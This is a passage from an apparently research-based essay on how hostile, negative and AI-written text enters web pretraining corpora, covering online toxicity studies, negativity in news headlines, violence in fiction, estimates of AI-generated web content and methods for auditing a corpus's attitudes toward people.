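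Self-reports could miss some disinhibition. Respondents answered nearly identical questions about the two settings in the same survey, which may have made their answers too consistent. If Suler is right about invisibility, people may also fail to notice when their online comments hurt someone, and so underreport their hostility. The surveys covered only political discussions, so they provide little evidence about gaming forums or celebrity gossip.

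Later research supports the link between online and offline behaviour. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. Each additional standard deviation of self-reported offline hostility was associated with 0.77 standard deviations more hostility online, and the relationship was strong in every country. Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen (2024), in *The offline roots of online hostility*, compared Danish users' tweets with official records rather than self-reports, and found that people with more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts.

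In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on American Twitter in 2020, and that divisive events drew in users who were not already disposed to hostility. A crawl made during divisive events could contain more hostile posts than one made a few months earlier, even if the writers' personalities had not changed.

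### Frequent posters

Suppose 3 writers in 100 are hostile and post ten times as often as the rest. If the other 97 write one post each, the three hostile writers write 30 of the 127 posts, or about 24%.

The amount of hostile text also depends on how many of these three people's posts are hostile. If all their posts are hostile, 24% of the text is hostile. If only a tenth are, the share is 2.4%, slightly below the 3% of writers who are hostile. In this example, the text exaggerates the proportion of hostile people only if more than about one in eight of their posts is hostile.

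Reddit appears to be well below that level. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, analysed 18 months of English comments from 2020 and 2021. They called an account abusive if it had ever posted a comment that scored above 0.9 on Perspective's scale for severe toxicity. These accounts made up 3.1% of all accounts and wrote 33.3% of all comments, but fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic, compared with 0.8% of comments across Reddit.

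Dedicated abusers wrote few of the toxic comments. The researchers grouped about half of the abusive accounts by behaviour. The largest group, 72% of those accounts, wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. Its typical member had posted 521 comments, 2.4% of them toxic. The most abusive group, about 4% of the accounts, wrote 3% of the toxic comments, and its typical member had posted 25 comments in total.

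The definition of an abusive account partly explains why such accounts were so active. Suppose every comment had the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being very toxic, whoever wrote it. The definition would then cover 39% of people who had posted 500 comments but only 0.5% of those who had posted five. The abusive accounts would be unusually active even though everyone was equally hostile.

Some other evidence suggests that hostile people post more. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) combined surveys with 9.25 million posts and found that politically hostile users posted more often and had more friends and followers. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a more general pattern in which a tiny minority writes most of the political content and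 most users only read it. People who only read leave no text for a crawler to collect, whether they are kind or hostile.

### How many people Americans blame

In three surveys, Lee, Neumann and colleagues asked 1,090 American adults to guess what Kumar and colleagues had found (*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, 2025). On average, participants guessed that more than 40% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, compared with the 3.1% in the study. In the first survey, their guess for these accounts' share of all comments, 38%, was much closer. Participants in the second survey greatly overestimated the number of accounts even though they were good at recognising which comments the classifier would flag as toxic.

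Participants who learned the actual figures from the researchers felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country than a control group did. Their general trust in human nature did not change.

The gap between 40% and 3.1% depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. Lee and colleagues recalculated the actual share with lower thresholds and got 13.9% of accounts at 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5. Lower thresholds also produce more false positives. When Kumar and colleagues checked comments scoring above 0.8 from accounts they had not classed as abusive, only 29% were toxic. But on comments that people had already rated, their strict threshold had a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.02, which together imply that it found only about 1% of the toxic ones. The 3.1% is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of accounts that ever post something toxic.

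### Eight platforms over three decades

In a broader study, *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) used Perspective to score about 500 million comments and counted those scoring above 0.6 as toxic. The oldest comments come from Usenet, a system of discussion groups that is older than the web. The ranges in the table are for collections on different topics, such as news, vaccines and conspiracy theories.

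| Platform | Years covered | Toxic share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Usenet had about as much toxicity as the large modern platforms, which suggests that toxicity doesn't require recommendation algorithms. Toxicity was highest on Gab and Voat, which had little moderation. The comparison can't test Suler's theory, because all eight platforms are online and share many of the same conditions. The topics are also more contentious than those in many ordinary forums.

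Avalle and colleagues found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment, but only between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 users were extremely toxic. As on Reddit, many users therefore seem to be occasionally rude, but few persistently abusive. Much of this rudeness is not hatred of a group. Kumar and colleagues read 500 of the toxic Reddit comments and classed 63% as insults and 14% as attacks on an identity. Half of the identity attacks were political.

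### How much of this text reaches a crawl

Common Crawl collects only public pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* notes that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. Posts that only members can see, such as those in private groups, are likely to be missing, so the toxicity of a social network is a poor guide to the text it contributes to a corpus.

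Training data includes public discussion forums and comment sections, which supplied 8.3% of the tokens that Wettig and colleagues labelled. It includes at least some Reddit threads, since Mendu and colleagues quote one from their audit. The format labels do not identify individual sites, so we can't tell from them how much comes from Reddit, hobby forums or newspaper comment sections. Developers can also lose comments during text extraction or exclude a whole forum, as the developers of the Japanese corpus did with 5channel.

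Avalle and colleagues found that between 1% and 9% of Reddit comments were toxic. If the same range held for all text in comment sections and discussion forums, toxic text from these pages would make up roughly 0.08% to 0.75% of all tokens in the corpus. Though small, that share could include a large part of the corpus's openly hostile text.

Most other web text comes from settings where Suler's causes are weaker. A company's employees write its product pages with customers in mind, and academics publish under their own names. Personal blogs fall in between. These formats can misrepresent people in other ways, as when news reports concentrate on conflict. Much everyday kindness is also missing from the web, because people usually don't write about things like spending an evening looking after a sick parent.

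### Describing people or describing training text

A researcher using a corpus to learn what people are like would have to correct for who posts, how often and in what setting, but a description of what a model was trained on doesn't need that correction. Pretraining averages the loss over tokens, so thirty hostile posts by three people carry as much weight as thirty hostile posts of the same length by thirty people, and an insult counts the same whether or not its writer would have said it in person.

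If insults appear mainly in comment threads, a model can learn to expect them there without expecting them in a letter or a manual. It may also learn from articles about the internet that comment sections are unrepresentative of people. But a thread contains little information about the people who read it without posting. Lee's participants had a lifetime of experience with people offline and still greatly overestimated the number of toxic accounts. A model that has learned about people mainly from text could make the same mistake.

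## Conflict and cruelty in news and fiction

Journalists and novelists supply much of what a model learns about people, and both look for conflict. They usually depict cruelty without endorsing it, but a model may not learn the writer's disapproval along with the cruelty.

### The same sentence in five texts

Suppose soldiers have burned a village, and five texts about it contain the sentence "They were rats, and we burned them out."

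| Text | Who says the sentence | What surrounds it | Does the work endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news report of the massacre | A captain, whom the reporter quotes | The number of dead and two survivors' accounts | No |
| A novel with a villain | The villain, in a speech to his men | The villagers' terror and, much later, the villain's ruin | No |
| A perpetrator's memoir | The author | His remorse, or his pride | It depends on the author |
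| A satire | A pompous narrator who recommends the method to other armies | Praise so absurd that readers see the mockery | No, though every sentence seems to |
| A novel that admires its cruel hero | The hero | A narrator who calls him brave and a plot that rewards him | Yes |

In the news report, the words "the captain told the court" are enough to show whose opinion the sentence expresses. The difference in wording can be just as small in the memoir, where a remorseful man writes "I told myself that they were rats" and a proud one writes only "they were rats".

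Satire is harder because the judgment may not be in the text. Jonathan Swift recommended that poor Irish parents sell their babies as food, and kept the tone of a helpful economist throughout. A reader who knows nothing about Swift has to infer from how monstrous the proposal is that he doesn't mean it.

A novelist can convey approval of a killing without stating it, by leaving the victims unnamed and letting the hero end up rich and loved. A news reporter may quote a judge who condemns a killing rather than condemn it directly. An auditor who looked only for the writer's own stated opinion would find none in either text, although the novel presents the killing favourably and the news report contains a clear condemnation of it.

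### Negative headlines

Upworthy, an American website known for stories that spread on social media, tested its headlines by showing visitors different versions at random and recording their clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, and the average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 views.

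Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so the result reflects the wording rather than the events. But the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which need not express ill will toward anyone. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, words associated with fear lowered it, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Readers' preference for negative words is therefore weak evidence that they like hostility. Despite this preference, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines (2.83% of words, against 2.62%).

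Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, separately analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. They confirmed the effect of negative words but found no significant effect of positive ones. Their statistical model, based on eleven features of wording, correctly predicted the more successful headline 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* extends the finding from clicks to sharing and notes that such a pattern would give journalists a reason to write more negative articles.

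American headlines became more negative between 2000 and 2019. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 popular outlets and found that the share expressing anger rose by 104%, fear by 150%, sadness by 54% and disgust by 29%, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30%. The trends were similar in the 18 outlets with headlines available for every year, so the arrival of new outlets does not explain them.

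The emotion labels are rough. The model's labels matched human labels on only 39% of headlines, although the human raters agreed with one another on only 36%. Simulations by Rozado and colleagues suggest that yearly averages over so many headlines can still follow a trend. But the averages can't show who is angry with whom. "Nurses furious over pay offer" expresses anger without contempt for people, and a calm headline can introduce a very hostile column.

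Headlines from right-leaning outlets were on average more negative than those from left-leaning ones. In OpenWebText, Gehman and colleagues found that unreliable news sites had a much higher share of toxic documents than reliable ones. Outside the United States, *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* describes a generally negative tone from 2020 to 2025, but it covers only headlines about a health system in trouble.

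News headlines can become angrier without making the whole corpus angrier. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) built versions of C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The later versions had slightly lower toxicity scores and more positive sentiment. News is only one part of the web, and the rest of the corpus apparently outweighed any change in the tone of news.

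### How much of a corpus is news or fiction

News articles and organisations' announcements made up 12.4% of the tokens in the Common Crawl text that Wettig and colleagues labelled. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) covers more than 90 crawls and counts documents rather than tokens. Home pages, news articles and blogs together make up over 65% of those documents.

News can make up a much larger share of a corpus that avoids copyrighted text. *The German Commons* (2025) describes an openly licensed German corpus with about 73 billion tokens of news, more than two fifths of the total. Nearly all of it is in the public domain, so much of it presumably comes from old newspapers.

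Fiction is harder to count. In a table compiled by Longpre and colleagues, books make up 16% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, 13% for Google's PaLM and 4.5% for the first Llama model. These figures include non-fiction and leave out stories and fan fiction posted on ordinary websites.

Even a reliable count of fiction would be a poor measure of how much conflict is in the training text, so an auditor would have to measure conflict directly. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports scores for 3.7 million documents from the Dolma corpus on features of storytelling, including conflict and the use of a character's point of view. Point of view was prominent in creative writing, but also in personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Across the features, pieces of creative writing differed from one another about as much as documents in the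 whole corpus did.

### Violence by heroes and villains

People seem to remember trouble better than good fortune. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* reviews experiments in which people passed stories from person to person. They recalled more from stories with negative events, and ambiguous events became negative as the stories were retold. This may help explain why storytellers rely so much on conflict.

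Much of the violence in stories comes from characters the audience is meant to like. *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender* gives the average number of violent acts per hour of film.

| Kind of act | Protagonists | Antagonists |
|---|---|---|
| All violent acts | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Fighting | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Using a lethal weapon | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Bullying, intimidation or torture | 1.3 | 2.2 |

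In the superhero films, the heroes were more violent overall than the villains, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for variation between reviewers. The villains did more of the bullying and torture. Counting violent scenes would therefore make the heroes look worse, although the films portray them sympathetically. These rates don't apply to fiction in general, because superhero films are an extreme genre and a text corpus contains their subtitles, reviews and plot summaries rather than the fights.

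*Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*, a study of actions in film scripts, found that characters who are kidnapped or drugged are more often women and those who are shot are more often men. It also mentions action stories in which the villain's death resolves the conflict. Such an ending punishes wrongdoing but also presents killing as the solution. Nobody appears to have counted how often wrongs are punished or condemned in the novels, scripts or fan fiction in a training corpus.

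### How books score for toxicity

Books score as more toxic than web pages. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) split a 339-billion-token corpus, mostly from Common Crawl, into 2,000-token samples and scored them for toxicity with Perspective. Across the corpus, 4.14% of samples scored 0.5 or more. The figure was 18% for BookCorpus2, a collection of mostly self-published books, and 11% for Stories, a set of web pages selected for resembling stories. It was below 1% for Wikipedia and for several collections of scientific papers and code.

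The samples were equally long, so the gap is not due to books being longer than web pages. But if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, each score is based on only about a sixteenth of a sample.

Longpre and colleagues also found that books were the most toxic part of The Pile. Books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other parts, yet a quality filter rated them highly. The team attributes the toxicity scores to strong language and erotic subjects, neither of which requires hostility toward people.

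When Arnett and colleagues studied public-domain collections, they counted overly graphic descriptions of violence as harmful. American newspapers and American, French and Italian collections scored highest, mostly for violence at the mildest of the three levels above zero. A vivid battle scene in a historical novel could plausibly receive such a score whatever the novelist thought of war.

None of these figures measures whether a text endorses what it depicts, so the 18% for BookCorpus2 could include both a novel whose villain threatens a child and a novel that celebrates such a threat.

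### Whether stories teach cruelty or the judgment of it

One concern is that a model trained to predict a torturer's next sentence has to learn how torturers talk and what frightens their victims. The author's disapproval of the torturer does not make those lines count for less in training. Stories also contain far more murder and betrayal than most people ever encounter, and a model has no everyday experience to compare them with.

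The reply is that models also train on the text in which a story condemns cruelty. A novel might describe a murderer who can't sleep, his brother's refusal to speak to him, and the victim's empty room. A model that predicts these passages well has learned that people respond to cruelty with horror and grief. On this view, a model can learn from stories about villains what makes them villains, and removing the cruelty from the corpus would remove those lessons too.

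This reply is a good reason not to count depicted cruelty as hostility, but a less convincing reason to expect a kind model, partly because developers split long texts into pieces. According to Prabhumoye and colleagues, models at the time typically processed at most 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once. A 100,000-word novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens, or about 65 pieces of 2,000 tokens. If the villain gives his speech in the tenth piece and is ruined in the sixtieth, the model never has the speech in its input when it predicts the punishment.

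The distance between a crime and its punishment or condemnation is less of a problem in news reports, which are short, and in fiction where the narrator shows disapproval in the same scene. Reviews and plot summaries put the crime and the punishment in one paragraph. Newer models such as Olmo 3 also train on much longer passages, which are more likely to include both.

A more serious difficulty is that in many stories the hero kills the villain and everyone celebrates. A model could learn from such stories that cruelty is wrong, or that it is wrong only when the victim doesn't deserve it. The second rule offers little protection, because people who incite massacres nearly always claim that the victims deserve them.

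Condemning an act also does not indicate how common such acts are. *Buffering the effects of bad news* cites research in which news about immoral acts weakened readers' belief in people's goodness, and reports that news about kindness reduced the harmful effects. Most news reports of terrorism or murder do not approve of it, so disapproval evidently does not stop readers from thinking less of people. A model might similarly learn that murder is terrible and that people are prone to it, an attitude closer to misanthropy than to cruelty.

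### Evidence that a model learns the judgment

An experiment could test this. Researchers would take a large set of stories and make a second version, replacing the remorse, the punishment and the narrator's disapproval with neutral text of the same length. They would then train two otherwise identical models, one on each version. If the model trained on the original stories condemned cruel acts that appeared in neither version, and the other model did not, the first model would have learned the stories' judgment and generalised it. The researchers would also need to test the models outside storytelling, for instance when giving advice to someone who wants revenge, because a model can write a good scene of remorse without applying its moral to anything else.

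No published experiment appears to have done this with stories about human characters. Some existing results bear on parts of the question.

Longpre and colleagues trained one model on The Pile and another on The Pile without its books, which are 6.9% of the data. The model without books scored an average of 6.2% lower, in relative terms, on measures of toxic output. After further training on the task, it was also 1.3% worse at recognising toxic language. Much of the 6.2% difference comes from a test on which the two models' margins of error overlap. If the differences are real, books help a model both to write offensive text and to recognise it. Recognising an insult is necessary for disapproving of it but does not imply disapproval.

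Prabhumoye and colleagues came closer to attaching a judgment to the text. They trained small models from scratch, adding a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most samples with high toxicity scores and a matching sentence before most samples with very low scores. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each opening from RealToxicityPrompts. When the prompt included the instruction to be non-toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation was about 61% lower than for a model trained without labels. Removing the toxic samples from training instead reduced this probability by only 17%.

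The models had learned to connect the label with the kind of text that followed. But most of the benefit depended on including the label in the prompt, so the models had learned to write either kind of text on request rather than to prefer one. The labels were also explicit, uniform and always placed before the text, whereas a novelist's judgment is usually indirect and often comes after the passage it applies to.

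Mendu and colleagues had six base models with ordinary pretraining continue 10,376 openings from web pages. A labeller read each opening together with its continuation and flagged the pair as promoting hate or violence in about 7% of cases where the opening did not promote harm, compared with 65% where it did. The 65% is inflated because the labeller could flag a pair for its opening alone. The 7% suggests that base models usually don't promote harm when the opening doesn't, though a continuation can avoid promoting harm by reporting neutrally, without condemning anything.

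## AI-written text in recent web crawls

Language models now write part of the text that later models train on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained text that a language model had written or revised. If this text is politer than what people write, the average tone of a web corpus could improve even if people have not become kinder.

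### About a quarter of pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They ran every page through Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples to recognise the writing patterns of language models. They also ran pages containing English through Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

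Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-written. Pages from before 2022 should contain almost no AI-written text, so the team treated flags on those pages as errors. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the early pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The team also measured how much AI-written text the detectors miss by running them on texts of known origin. They then used a statistical model to correct the counts for both kinds of error, and estimated the AI-written share at 23.6% for August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

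The uncertainty is larger than this interval because a rise in flags after 2021 can mean more AI-written text or more false alarms, and the data are not enough to fully separate the two. The main estimate assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021. Other versions of the model with this assumption gave 22.3% to 24.2%, except one that held the AI share constant over time and fitted the data very badly. A version with constant error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data worse than the main model. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate change gradually, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. The main estimate also depends mostly on Open Pangram, because Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls.

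Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the highest-ranked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. It was higher on pages only in English (32.8%) than on pages with no English (17.0%), although the second figure is less certain.

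### Why Pew found 10%

Pew Research Center ran the same detector on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English is 32.8%, so the two estimates disagree even more when the comparison is limited to English.

Much of the gap comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded about 42% of Common Crawl pages because they had too little main text, while Pew sampled from all English pages. If none of the excluded pages had any AI-written text, 32.8% of the included pages would be about 19% of all pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they had not first extracted the main text. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the whole range is higher.

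The two teams also set different thresholds for calling a page AI-written. Pew Research Center says it chose a threshold that brought Open Pangram's results close to those of a commercial detector from the same company. At that threshold, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% at the threshold Visokay and colleagues used. With its stricter threshold, Pew probably missed more of the lightly edited pages.

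Pew did not correct for detector error, but this explains less of the gap. Suppose its detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages and caught only 66% of AI-written ones, the lowest rate for English in the tests by Visokay and colleagues. The correction would then raise the AI-written share from 10% to (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.66 − 0.01), or about 14%.

### New pages and old ones

A crawl includes many pages that are older than ChatGPT. When Pew looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 10% to 35%. Only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. If they are, the two figures imply that a little over a quarter of the whole sample is newer than ChatGPT.

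For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled addresses from the Internet Archive, took the oldest stored copy of each page, and ran a commercial Pangram detector on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew considers this in line with its own 35%, but the two figures cover different periods. Pew's figure includes pages from the months just after ChatGPT's release, when few people were publishing AI-written text.

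Graphite, a company that helps websites rank well in search results, gives an even higher estimate. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the AI-generated share of new articles at about 50%, with little change since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counts an article as AI-generated only if detectors attribute most of its text to AI writing or assistance. It averaged the results of three detectors. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector and gave figures 3.3 points higher on average. Articles are a narrower category than web pages, which include shop listings and contact details.

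| Study | Text covered | Share that is AI-written or AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
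| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The AI-written share of all pages can rise while the AI-written share of new articles stays steady, because each crawl picks up new pages and loses some old ones. This doesn't explain why the rise became faster. Perhaps AI-written text spread later to shop listings and other pages that are not articles, or site owners began using AI to rewrite old pages.

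All four teams used at least one Pangram detector, so their estimates may share some errors. All the estimates are far below a 2022 forecast by Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the forecast was that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

### Whether AI-written text is more positive

Dolezal and colleagues also compared the sentiment of AI-written and other websites, scoring positivity from 0 to 1. Sites that the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted averaged 0.70, and the rest averaged 0.34. The share of sampled pages that were positive tended to be higher in months when more of the new text was AI-written (a correlation of 0.56). If the two averages applied to the whole crawl, an AI share of 24% would raise its average score from 0.34 to about 0.43.

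This is a large difference, but it is weak evidence about attitudes toward people. The classifier was trained on tweets and applied to only the first 500 characters of each text, and the study did not measure toxicity or politeness. A page that begins "Welcome to our bright, modern dental clinic" would probably count as positive. The comparison also doesn't match pages by purpose. If people use AI mainly to write advertisements, AI-written pages will be more cheerful than the rest of the web even if human copywriters would have written equally cheerful ones. The monthly correlation is weak evidence for a similar reason, because the AI share rose over the period and anything else that rose with it would produce a correlation too.

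Pew's vocabulary data also suggest a promotional tone. Pew counted words that language models overuse, including "boasts", "vibrant", "valuable" and "perfectly". On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 per 10,000 in 2026. Nearly all of the increase had happened by early 2024, although the AI share kept growing, so the word count is a poor guide to the amount of AI-written text.

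Comparing texts of one kind avoids some of these problems. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares English-language petitions from four countries written before and after the site added an AI writing tool. The later petitions had somewhat more positive sentences and fewer neutral ones. This modest increase is consistent with the suspicion that much of the gap Dolezal and colleagues found comes from the kinds of page people use AI to write.

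Other research is less consistent. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that studies regularly find AI-generated text more neutral than human writing but differ on whether it is more positive or more negative. In one study, AI-generated news articles contained less fear and anger than human-written ones, while in another, AI-generated hotel reviews were more emotional. The news result is the most relevant to hostility, though anger is not the same as ill will.

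### Sales copy and conversations with an assistant

A dog-walking company might use AI to write "We treat every dog like family and can't wait to meet yours," a friendly sentence meant to win customers. A model trained on thousands of web pages with sentences like this learns how businesses address customers, which it could already have learned from text by human copywriters.

Published conversations with AI assistants can show an AI helping a person. For example, a woman might post an exchange in which she pastes a confusing letter from the tax office, and the assistant explains each paragraph and tells her which deadline matters. If training text influences how a model treats people, this exchange seems more relevant than a cheerful advertisement, because the model will later be in the assistant's position.

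Not all published conversations would be good examples. They include the user's messages, and Hu and colleagues found more hostility toward outsiders in users' messages than in chatbots' replies. People may also be more likely to post a conversation that went strangely wrong than an ordinary, helpful one.

Visokay and colleagues, Pew, and Dolezal and colleagues did not count such conversations separately. Their detectors respond to writing style, so they could flag both a sales page and an assistant's explanation. The high AI share on .com sites suggests that sales copy is much more common than assistants' explanations, so an AI share of 24% doesn't mean that 24% of pages show helpful behaviour.

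### Fewer hateful pages per hundred

AI-written pages could lower the hateful share of a crawl just by adding to the total number of pages. Suppose that 0.3% of human-written pages and 0.05% of AI-written pages are hateful (both rates are invented). If 24% of pages are AI-written, the hateful share of the whole crawl is 0.76 × 0.3% + 0.24 × 0.05%, or 0.24%, which is one fifth lower than among human-written pages alone. With Pew's AI share of 10%, it would be 0.275%.

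The share of hateful pages can fall without any of them disappearing. At these rates, a crawl of a million human-written pages would have 3,000 hateful ones. Adding 316,000 AI-written pages, or 24% of the new total, would add about 158 more. The training data would then contain more hateful text than before, mixed with a larger amount of other text.

The true share of AI-written pages that are hateful could also be higher than 0.05%. For example, someone could use a language model to turn a crude rant about immigrants into a calm argument for expelling them, which a toxicity classifier would probably miss. If the true share were above 0.3%, AI-written text would raise the overall hateful share instead of lowering it.

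Classifier errors could make the change look larger than it is. The hypothetical classifier described earlier catches 80% of hateful pages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of AI-written pages, because they contain less swearing, the flagged share of the crawl would fall from 2.23% to 1.83%. This drop of 0.4 percentage points is nearly seven times the real change, and almost all of it comes from fewer false alarms.

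### Crawled pages and training text

These estimates all describe crawled or archived pages. Developers train on a filtered selection of such pages, so the AI-written share of training tokens could be higher or lower.

AI-written text probably makes up a larger share of tokens than of pages, because it appears more often on longer pages. Visokay and colleagues found it on 30% of pages with at least 300 words, but on only 15–17% of shorter ones. This comparison assumes that the detectors miss the same proportion of AI-written text at every length. Counting every token on these pages as AI-written would overstate the AI's contribution, since a page counts even if a person wrote it and a model only edited it.

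Filters could have a larger effect, either raising or lowering the share of AI-written text. The FineWeb-Edu filter removed about 95% of the text on product pages, so it would presumably remove a lot of AI-written sales copy. But a filter that favours clear explanations might keep AI-written explanations more often than human-written ones. If AI-written pages make up 24% of a crawl and are half as likely as other pages to pass a filter, they make up about 14% of the pages that remain. If they are twice as likely to pass, they make up about 39%.

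C4 and most of the crawls in FineWeb predate ChatGPT, so AI-written text can have had little effect on the audits of those corpora. It matters more for developers who rely on recent crawls.

The studies also provide little information about the pages where openly hostile text is most common. Common Crawl misses many social networks, and Visokay and colleagues gave each page with many comments a single score. AI-written text could therefore be common on business websites and rare in angry comment threads. If so, almost all the hostile text in the crawl would still be written by humans.

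## How to audit a corpus for attitudes toward humanity

Nobody appears to have counted attitudes toward humanity in a pretraining corpus, but the methods exist. An auditor would need written definitions of the attitudes, a representative sample of pages, and a way to correct for labelling errors. People would also have to read thousands of pages, because the attitudes are rare and classifiers make too many mistakes.

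### What to record

The people who label the text, known as coders, need a codebook that tells them what to record. For each attitude toward people that a passage expresses, they would note:

- the target, which can be one person, a group, an opponent of the writer's side, or humanity
- the stance, which can be favourable, unfavourable or mixed
- whose voice expresses it, such as the writer's, a quoted speaker's or a fictional character's
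- whether the text as a whole endorses it
- whether it is a judgment of what people are like, a wish to harm or help them, or both

Three invented passages illustrate this. The first is from a novel: "'You are a stain on this planet, every one of you,' said the general. Mara thought of the neighbours who had shared their last bread with her, and pushed the boat out." The second is from a teacher's blog: "We have fouled every river we ever drank from. I teach children to test the water, because somebody has to start cleaning it." The third is a forum comment: "Most people are decent. I still hope we stop having children, because even a good life hurts too much."

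| | Novel | Blog | Forum comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Humanity | Humanity | Humanity |
| Stance | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Voice | A character | The writer | The writer |
| Endorsed by the text? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judgment or wish | Judgment | Judgment, and a wish to help | Judgment, and a wish for humanity to die out |

A tool that measured only tone would probably rate the teacher's blog as more negative than the comment, although the teacher wants people to do well and the commenter hopes for a world without them. The codebook needs a separate option for people like the commenter, who want humanity to end without violence.

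The novel also shows Mara's gratitude to her neighbours. Coders would record this as a second attitude with its own target.

A coder who saw only the general's line could not tell whether the novel endorses it, so coders need the surrounding page and the option to answer "can't tell". Hartmann and colleagues similarly recommend that automated tools take the speaker, the target and the preceding text as input. If that information is missing, the tool should report this instead of scoring the text as if context didn't matter.

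### Choosing the pages

A simple random sample would contain very few pages from rare kinds of site. If one page in 5,000 comes from a forum for misanthropes, a sample of 10,000 pages would include about two such pages.

Visokay and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their study of AI-written text by sampling in two stages. They divided the sites in each crawl into six groups by how central they are in the web's network of links. They then drew 20,000 sites per crawl, taking a larger proportion from the small groups and every site from the most central group, which has only about 900. Finally, they drew pages at random from each chosen site.

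The auditor must weight each page to undo the oversampling. If a site had a 1-in-50 chance of selection and they drew 10 of its 400 pages, each of those pages had a 1-in-2,000 chance of selection and so represents 2,000 pages. Visokay and colleagues also adjusted their results to match the crawl's mix of languages, page lengths, site groups and types of web address.

An audit of attitudes should group pages by kind of site, such as news, forums, fiction, religious sites and shops. The format labels that Wettig and colleagues developed would be a good start, and a small pilot could show which groups have the most relevant pages. Suppose forums supply 5% of a corpus's pages, and coders read 5,000 forum pages and 5,000 others. If they find 100 hostile pages in the forums and 10 elsewhere, 1.1% of the pages they read are hostile. Weighting each group by its share of the corpus gives an estimate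 of 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.29%, for the whole corpus.

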